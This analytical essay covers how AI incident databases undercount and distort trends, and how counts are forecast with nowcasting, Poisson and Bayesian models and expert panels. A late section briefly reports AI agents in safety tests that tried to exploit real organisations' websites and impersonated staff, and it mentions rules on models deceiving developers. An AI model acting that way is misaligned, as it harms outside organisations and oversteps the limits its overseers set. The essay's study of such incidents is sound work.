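The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near harms. Volunteers submit news articles and other documents, and human editors group them into incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026.

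Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The count can change noticeably if one of these volunteers stops or takes up a new subject.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead. Language models sort clusters of articles from a news service into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By mid-September 2026, the OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards combined. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a case that returns to the news months later, at a trial for example, may appear as a new event.

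The two databases can give very different trends for the same harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched both for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD monitor had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one and three remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. This reduced an almost tenfold rise to a threefold rise based on four cases.

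Entries also differ in how many harms they cover. Most of the 2025 matches in the AI Incident Database described individual cases or safety tests, but two general reports covered so many people that the estimated number of harms for the year was between 10,014 and 110,025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether repeated failures of one model are one incident or many as an unsolved question.

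Company disclosures and lawsuits depend less on press coverage, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses both. OpenAI publishes how many complaints it receives under the EU's Digital Services Act and how many moderation actions it takes, and Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans. These figures rise when a company gets better at detecting misuse, even if misuse stays the same. They can also jump for administrative reasons. When OpenAI removed a feature that made shared conversations discoverable, the clean-up accounted for over 80% of its own-initiative moderation actions in 2024, and the paper excludes those actions.

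The lawsuit data come from a George Washington University database of 411 separate cases, 173 of which concerned generative or frontier AI and began between 2023 and 2025. Filings depend on what lawyers think they can win as well as on harm, and a plaintiff may sue long after the event.

### The share that gets recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. In a hypothetical case where half of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, the database would contain 1.6% of all incidents. If the pass rate then rose to 55% at every stage, the share would be 2.8%, and the count would grow by 77% even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

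Incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone can report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

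A constant bias barely distorts a trend. If a database always records 2% of incidents, its count grows as fast as the true number. But the recorded share can change, and it can even move in the opposite direction from the danger. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, cites research showing that news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer.

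Analysts can sometimes estimate what share of incidents has been recorded by comparing two lists. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 50, and 10 appear on both. If the lists are independent, the first includes about 20% of all incidents, because it includes 10 of the 50 on the second, so the total is about 500. But if the compilers read the same newspapers, 25 incidents might appear on both lists, and the same calculation would give a total of only 200. The FlightFinder researchers decided against this method because their lists were not independent. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same sources, so comparing them would probably make the record look more complete than it is.

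### Correcting for late reports

Incident counts for recent months are too low because some reports have yet to arrive. Abraham and colleagues correct for this with nowcasting, a public health method that divides the count so far by the share of incidents usually recorded by that stage. If the database has ten incidents from last month and usually has 40% of a month's incidents by now, the estimate is 25.

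The reporting delay varies widely by type of incident. For self-driving cars, it averaged 170 days, but the fitted curve implies a median of about 17, so a few very late reports account for much of the average. For deepfakes, the median since 2021 was one day, and the database had 98% of incidents within four months. An analyst who applied the deepfake delays to self-driving cars would mistake missing reports for a fall in incidents.

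Nowcasting works only if delays stay the same, and the editors' choices can change them. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2025) listed 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025. Atherton (2026) listed 108 for November to January and, judging by the numbering, there were 109 for February to April. For May to July 2026, Atherton listed 148, a rise of more than a third. But that batch included older reporting that the editors had worked through, with clusters of cases from Kosovo and cases involving self-driving cars.

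Counting incidents by the date they happened can avoid this false jump, but past totals then keep changing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database revises its figures for earlier years, so a model fitted to last year's download may have used different counts from those online today. The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of its reporting lag, which analysts can use to check whether delays have changed.

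### Finding a measure of exposure

Self-driving cars have an unusually good measure of exposure, because companies that test them in California must report their mileage. The cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles there from December 2020 to November 2024. Abraham and colleagues matched this mileage with 39 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which gives a rate of 1.67 per million miles. Monthly counts were roughly flat while the rate fell gradually, but not by a statistically significant amount. Some of the incidents happened outside California, so the mileage doesn't cover them all.

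Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. One study instead used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users had given eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. It also included Google searches for "deepfake" to separate media attention from risk. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% fewer to about four times as many, which is too wide to determine how much to correct for attention.

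The correction for exposure is just as uncertain. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period in the analysis, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the number of stars, which measures exposure, had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the stars had grown faster than the incidents for other reasons. The date of the main increase also depends on the analysis settings. Their preferred analysis puts it in March 2022, while a finer division of the same data shows two rises, in October 2021 and January 2023.

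Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, compared incidents with use for frontier AI as a whole. Their incident index averages four series: the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic's disclosures and lawsuits. Their usage index includes user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold and use 19-fold, so incidents relative to use fell by about 80%. When the researchers left out one or two series at a time, the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions.

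That test shows that no single series produces the result, but it can't reveal a bias that several series share. If databases and courts recorded a shrinking share of incidents, the ratio would fall even if safety hadn't improved. The researchers suspect that under-reporting is growing, but it would explain the whole decline only if the recorded share had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. Better detection by companies, by contrast, makes the decline look smaller than it was.

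The size of the decline also depends heavily on how AI use is measured. Relative to business spending on AI models, incidents in the AI Incident Database fell by 91%. The ratio of OpenAI's moderation figures to ChatGPT messages, the only comparison within one company, fell by only about 12% from 2024 to 2025. With three yearly figures at most, the evidence supports a direction of change but not a growth rate that a forecaster could extrapolate.

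Mengesha and colleagues define one harm narrowly, then estimate exposure and total harm separately. In their self-harm study, exposure is the number of conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all chatbots and estimated about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often chatbots responded badly, which gave 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful responses therefore rose while their rate fell from 60% to 33%.

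Matches in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold while estimated harm rose 1.7-fold, so on those estimates the share of harm recorded would have risen roughly 3.6-fold. If only the individual cases count (two in 2024 and six in 2025), the share would have risen 1.8-fold. The counts are tiny and a database entry is not the same as a harmful response, but either figure suggests that the raw count greatly overstated the growth in harm.

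The estimated fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models, because the estimate of exposure cancels out when harm is divided by it. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the true rate fell less than estimated. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% probability that exposure was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both were growing; the remaining 31% was unclassifiable. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report their failed attempts.

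### A check against compulsory reports

California also requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check the AI Incident Database. The correlation between the monthly series from the two sources was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it to no more than 0.20. When they sorted the months of each series into phases of risk, such as rapid growth or a stable high level, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% by chance.

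Some of this mismatch arises because the database also includes incidents elsewhere and incidents with Tesla's driver assistance, which needs a human supervisor. The two series would therefore differ even if journalists covered every collision. Press coverage also affects the database's counts. The company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the following months because the case attracted so much coverage. A model fitted to the database would have missed the largest change in exposure of that period.

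The researchers also read the database's reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's arrival and Cruise's withdrawal. They already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test. But the text of the reports contained information about exposure that the monthly totals left out.

### When the classifier changes

Counting only severe incidents, or only those involving deepfakes, requires classifying incidents first. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database by type and severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents.

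The experts often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. The experts then agreed on final labels, and four of the eight models matched their EU risk levels less than chance would predict. When models classified an incident three times, how often they gave the same answer ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6.

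With better instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the experts in every category. But MIT developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for other incidents. In categories with one rating per incident, changing a single answer moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points.

Replacing the model that classifies incidents can create a false trend. Suppose a database adds 100 similar incidents a year, and the old classifier labels 20% of them severe while the new one labels 30% severe. If only new incidents go through the new classifier, severe incidents appear to rise by half. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database, which avoids that jump but changes the labels on past incidents. Anyone who has fitted a statistical model to the old labels will then have to refit it, and will need an archived copy of the old classifier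 to fairly score forecasts made with those labels.

### Which relationships are likely to change

Media attention is probably the least stable influence on incident counts. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The fiftieth chatbot lawsuit may get much less coverage than the first. The share of a new kind of harm that gets recorded could therefore rise quickly and then decline, even if the harm itself grows steadily.

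Incident counts can change when a reporting law takes effect. According to Sidhu and colleagues, serious incidents must be reported within two to 15 days under the EU AI Act, and critical safety incidents within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's definition covers only harm that has happened, whereas California's includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted California's definition for a law that takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of these laws requires the reports to be public, so public counts may barely change at first but could jump if a regulator later releases its files.

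The mix of uses is also changing, which can alter the true incident rate even if no system becomes more or less safe. Suppose ordinary chatbot tasks cause one incident per million and tasks by AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, cause ten. If agents' share of all tasks grows from 1% to 10%, the average rate rises from 1.09 to 1.9 per million. A model that treats all tasks alike would show a 74% increase in danger. Separate rates for chatbots and agents would show no increase, but public data on use rarely distinguish the two.

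A model fitted only to counts extrapolates all of these changes together. It can forecast well for years because growing use and attention happen to push the count up steadily, and then fail when either slows down. The count alone won't show which one changed. Someone who knows that the database's editors are about to work through a backlog, or that a regulator will soon publish its reports, could improve on the model's forecast of the count, even if she knows nothing about whether AI is becoming safer.

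## Forecasting AI incidents with count models and expert panels

Incident counts are whole numbers that can't fall below zero, and chance moves a small count by a larger percentage than a big one. Poisson regression allows for both. It assumes that incidents happen independently at some average rate. If the expected number in a year is λ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

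If an analyst expects three incidents of some kind a year, a Poisson model gives a 5% chance of none and a 10% chance of exactly five. Poisson regression lets the expected number of incidents per year, λ, change over time.

At a forecasting hackathon in 2025, a team fitted such a model to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database. Leaving out some smoothing, its equation is

log λ = a + b × year + c × max(0, year − 2021)

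This has the same shape as Epoch's broken line for its capabilities index, but on a logarithmic scale, so the expected count grows by one constant percentage a year before 2021 and another after it. If b is 0.10 and c is 0.27, those rates are about 11% and 45%. The team chose 2021 because recorded incidents began to rise steeply around then. It also gave recent years more weight and added a rule against falling totals. A second regression divided each year's total among seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use.

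The data for 2025 covered only part of the year, so the team estimated the annual total by dividing the count so far by the share of incidents that had occurred by the same month in earlier years. For example, if the database has 210 incidents from January to September, and those months usually account for 75% of the total, the estimate is 280. This method does not account for late reports. If 30 more incidents from those nine months are not yet in the database, the estimate should be 320. The team acknowledged this flaw and proposed nowcasting to correct it.

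### A backtest decided by one year

The team tested the model by forecasting each year from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. The naive baseline took the average of the previous three years and multiplied it by the recent growth rate.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Error of Poisson model | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
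| Average | – | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The baseline was more accurate in two of the three years, and the model had the lower average error because of 2024. The baseline is also weak, because a three-year average is centred two years before the forecast year and one year's growth can't make up the difference. Plain trend extrapolation is a harder test. Repeating the growth rate from 2022 to 2023 gives 149 × 149/98 ≈ 227 for 2024, an error of 12, compared with 11 for the model.

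As in Epoch's backtest, the model was also built with hindsight. A forecaster at the start of 2022 would have had only one year of faster growth to use in placing the hinge.

The 2023 result shows a limit of the Poisson assumption. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a forecast of 120 has a standard deviation of about 11, and the actual count of 149 was 2.6 standard deviations above the forecast. Real incident counts vary more than a Poisson model allows because incidents come in clusters and the rate itself is uncertain. For its prediction intervals, the team used a negative binomial distribution, which allows extra variation, and adjusted the width until the 90% intervals contained all three outcomes. Three years are too few to confirm that width, because intervals that each have only a 60% chance of containing the outcome would still contain all three about 22% of the time.

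### The forecast so far

The model's median forecast was 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, with a 90% interval for 2030 of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team called this a 6- to 11-fold rise in five years, but it measured the rise from 215 incidents, the total its table gives for 2024. Measured from the model's median for 2025, the rise is 4- to 8-fold.

The model's median forecasts grow by 43 to 45% every year, almost exactly the 44% growth from 2023 to 2024. Repeating that growth six times from 215 gives 1,941, so despite its complexity the model is close to a trend extrapolation. It forecasts recorded incidents, so its growth includes any growth in AI use and reporting. The team expected the EU AI Act to raise recorded incidents at first and reduce severe failures later, but left the law out of the model.

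The first outcome was above the forecast. According to the security website RockCyber, Stanford's AI Index counted 362 incidents in 2025, 60 more than the model's median, even though the team already had data for part of the year. The two sources count incidents differently, since the AI Index has 233 for 2024 and the team had 215. Raising the forecast in the same proportion gives 327, still about 10% too low. The AI Index had also recorded growth of 56.4% from 2023 to 2024, and the same growth the next year would have given 364 incidents, almost exactly the actual count. The more elaborate model was less accurate than this simple extrapolation, though one year's result doesn't show that extrapolation is a good method.

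The model forecast 438 incidents for the whole of 2026. Editors had already added up to 467 to the database between the end of January, when it had reached incident 1361, and mid-November, when they added incident 1828. But the forecast covers only incidents that happen in 2026, and many of the additions are older. Of the first 122 incidents in Atherton's list for May to July, 72 have dates in 2026. If that share held for all the additions since February, only about 280 of them would count towards the forecast.

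The total for 2026 will keep rising long after December. The same 122 incidents include 37 from 2025, added at least four months after that year ended. Deliberate searches also affect the share. From February to April, Atherton was searching news sources in southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed, some from 2023 and 2024. The forecast of 438 could therefore still prove too high or too low, and anyone who wants to score it should choose the download date in advance.

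The split by kind of risk looks less accurate. The model forecast that malicious use would fall from 39% of incidents in 2024 to 25% in 2025. MIT reports that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which belong to that category, rose as a share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025. The whole category could still have shrunk if other kinds of misuse fell, but the forecast drop more likely arose because the team blended its forecast shares with historical averages and an equal split among the seven categories, which pulls the largest category down.

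### Expert forecasts of large harms

A count of all incidents gives a deepfake advertisement and a mass-casualty accident the same weight. Forecasters rely on expert panels for rare, severe incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

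Both groups of forecasters also said when such an event would happen if it happened at all, giving a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and 50% by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives a chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The medians come from separate questions, so the result is approximate, but it can be turned into a rate like the one in a Poisson model. If events arrive at an average of r a year, the chance of at least one in T years is

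1 − e^(−rT)

The experts' answers imply an r of about 3% a year until 2031, 5% from then until 2035 and 4% after that, which is nearly constant over a quarter of a century. If AI use grows many times over in that period, r can only stay this steady if the chance of disaster per unit of use falls steeply. The experts may expect better safeguards, or they may not have considered growth in use. Asking them how much they expect use to grow would help to distinguish these explanations.

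Past data can hardly correct such a forecast. The probability of a decade without an event is 90% at a rate of 1% a year, 67% at 4%, and 37% at 10%. A quiet decade would therefore be consistent with all three rates, although the highest is ten times the lowest.

None of these forecasts can be scored soon, and early scoring would favor high forecasts because only a "yes" can settle the question before the end of 2050. If an event happens in 2029, the superforecasters' 70% earns a Brier score of 0.09 and the public's 35% earns 0.42, where lower is better. If no event happens by the end of 2050, the public's forecast will score better, but that score won't be known for another 24 years.

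Someone also has to decide what counts as AI-driven. Atherton's list for May to July includes a report linking a purportedly AI-enabled targeting system to a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school. Judges could agree on the number of deaths in such a case and still disagree about whether it was AI-driven. The wording also matters in the panel's question about government restrictions. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

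No catastrophe on record has killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe on that scale by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before one that large could happen. Extrapolating incident counts can't account for this effect, because a rise in small incidents raises the forecast for large ones.

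Another expert panel, in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, was much more pessimistic. It judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as usual. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85% if those 18 risks were independent, but could be little more than 10% if they were all likely to occur together.

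Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event with a far lower threshold for deaths. MIT's experts could also count intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, which explains some of the gap. The rest may come from the choice of experts or from asking about risks one at a time. Analysts who rely on one panel for "the expert view" should know that another panel might have given a very different number.

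### Cybercrime losses

Experts in the same survey forecast the annual losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. These losses cover far more than AI incidents, and many of the crimes may involve no AI. They rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The table extends that trend and compares it with the median expert's forecasts, in billions of dollars. The last column is the midpoint of the two expert forecasts on a logarithmic scale.

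| Year | Trend | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, rapid AI progress | Midpoint of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27 | 25 | 31 | 28 |
| 2028 | 43 | 35 | 50 | 42 |
| 2031 | 87 | 46 | 70 | 57 |

For 2026 and 2028, the trend is almost identical to the experts' midpoint, so averaging them would change little. The panellists probably started from the same past figures. The trend and the experts' forecasts disagree only for 2031, when even the rapid-progress forecast is below the trend. From 2028 to 2031, the experts' medians imply growth of about 10% a year under slow progress and 12% under rapid progress, both less than half the past rate.

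People often flatten long-run growth in their forecasts, as Fildes and colleagues observed, and the sharp drop in forecast growth after 2028 looks like an example. Many panellists argued that deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages would increase fraud, and those who forecast high losses thought that AI favours attackers. Given these arguments, it's hard to see why growth should slow so sharply. But AI also helps defenders, and few quantities grow by 27% a year for nine years.

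The trend is also fragile, because it uses only two observations. Growth of 20% a year instead of 27% would give $63 billion in 2031, and 30% would give $101 billion. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion under rapid progress, so the experts did not rule out the trend's $87 billion. Averaging the trend and the experts' midpoint on a logarithmic scale, with equal weights, gives a 2031 forecast of about $70 billion. No track record supports equal weights, but they keep a planner from relying entirely on two data points or on an unexplained slowdown.

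The midpoint also assumes that slow and rapid progress are equally likely. An analyst could take better probabilities from another survey, but should check the exact wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an early report on the panel after misdescribing a question that asked for a prediction of people's later judgement.

The forecasts give annual figures, but each is conditional on how fast AI progresses up to 2030, so nobody can say until then which of the two forecasts for 2026 should be scored. If losses in 2026 turn out to be $40 billion, though, both will have been too low.

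### Combining an expert's estimate with a count

When a kind of incident is rare but has some history, an analyst can use Bayes' rule to combine an expert's estimate with the recorded count. In an invented example, an expert expects 6 incidents a year with a standard deviation of 3, or an 80% range of about 2.6 to 10. The database then records 20 incidents in two years.

The usual prior for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution, because it makes the calculation simple. It has two parameters:

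a = mean²/SD² = 36/9 = 4
b = mean/SD² = 6/9 ≈ 0.67

The updated estimate is

(a + incidents) / (b + years) = (4 + 20) / (0.67 + 2) = 9.0 a year

The expert's opinion counts as if she had observed 4 incidents in eight months. It gets a weight of 0.67/2.67, or 25%, and the observed average of 10 a year gets the other 75%. The expert's weight falls with each additional year of data, whereas it would stay fixed in an average with equal weights.

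Now suppose the analyst suspects a structural break, such as a change in how the database collects reports. She can halve the weight of the data by treating them as 10 incidents in one year:

(4 + 10) / (0.67 + 1) = 8.4 a year

Discounting the data raises the expert's weight from 25% to 40%. Because the expert's estimate of 6 is below the observed 10, this lowers the combined estimate whether the incident rate rose or fell at the break. If the analyst suspects that incidents have become more common, the forecast moves in the wrong direction unless the expert also revises her estimate. If an expert who knows the cause of the break raises her estimate to 15, with a standard deviation of 6, the combined estimate would be about 11.5.

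The expert's stated uncertainty matters as much as her estimate. If her standard deviation were 1 instead of 3, her estimate of 6 would get 75% of the weight against the full two years of data, and the combined estimate would be 7.0. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so an analyst who accepts them unchecked will often give the expert too much weight. A panel gives some protection, because disagreement among its members widens the prior. If half of them say 3 and half say 9, the disagreement alone produces a standard deviation of 3.

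The expert must also form her estimate without using the 20 incidents, or the formula counts them twice.

For totals as large as those in the hackathon project, this kind of pairing gives expert estimates almost no weight. An expert who expects 300 incidents a year with a standard deviation of 150 is just as uncertain in relative terms, but two years of data would reduce the weight on her estimate to less than 1%. The formula assumes that hundreds of incidents determine the rate to within a few per cent. That overstates the precision when counts vary as much as they did in 2023, and it doesn't allow for a different rate next year.

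### Incidents with almost no history

In late October 2026, AI agents in a safety test run by the firm Trajectory Labs reportedly tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. This was one of several cases that year in which agents under test entered, or tried to enter, real organisations' systems. There were almost no such cases to count before 2026.

A Poisson regression can't give a useful estimate of growth when all the recorded incidents fall in the latest year. If a database has no cases from 2021 to 2025 and four in 2026, the best-fitting growth rate is infinite, because any finite rate would imply some expected incidents in the earlier years. An analyst who uses only the 2026 data can estimate a rate of 4 incidents a year, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 10.2, but can't estimate growth.

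The Bayesian formula can fail here as well. An expert might have said in 2020 that she expected 2 such incidents a year, with a standard deviation of 2. Her estimate implies about a 20% chance of four or more in a given year. After five years without a case, the formula cuts her rate to 0.18 a year and puts the chance of four or more in 2026 at about 1 in 1,800. Her original estimate was reasonable, and the five years without a case should have changed it little, because hardly anyone was then testing agents capable of breaking into a real system. If the analyst measures exposure by the number of such tests instead of by years, those five years have little effect on the forecast.

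Categories and definitions are unsettled too. For February to April 2026, Atherton counted seven failures of AI agents and other workflow software, and five cybersecurity cases in a separate group. For May to July, Atherton combined the two into one group of 11 and left several cases from late July for the next list. The three separate October events at Epoch AI share one incident number. Official counts may leave out some test cases. The California definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote covers a model deceiving its developer, but not in evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour.

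When counts are this low, Abraham and colleagues suggest having experts place a kind of incident in one of six phases, which run from no known cases through rare occurrence and rapid expansion to rare and mitigated. A table then gives the probabilities of moving between phases. In their hypothetical example, a harm in the rare occurrence phase has a 65% chance of staying there for another period and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly. The chance that it stays there for two periods is 0.65², or 42%.

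Real probabilities would have to come from the histories of other harms, and Abraham and colleagues studied only two. Recorded incidents with self-driving cars jumped after fatal accidents in 2016 and 2018 and returned to normal within six to 12 months. Deepfake risk rose in 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The researchers attribute the difference to control, since a few identifiable companies run the cars while anonymous users can freely copy deepfake software. Incidents during tests should resemble the self-driving cases as long as a few developers and testing firms run the tests, because those organizations can stop testing. If capable agents become freely available, deepfakes may be the better guide. Experts have to judge which history applies, because it can't be determined from incident counts.

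It is unclear whether experts would have foreseen the 2026 cases. In a survey that closed in June, the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster, but that is a much broader prediction than agents attacking outside organisations during a test. Asking experts now would prove little, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how well they predicted it.

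A panel could instead name kinds of incident that no database yet contains and give each a probability that at least three cases will appear within a year. The organisers would score those probabilities and also record any new kinds of incident that nobody had named. They would need a long list, because scores on a short one may differ little. If an expert gives ten kinds a 10% chance each and one of them appears, her Brier score is 0.09, barely better than the 0.10 for someone who gave every kind a 0% chance.
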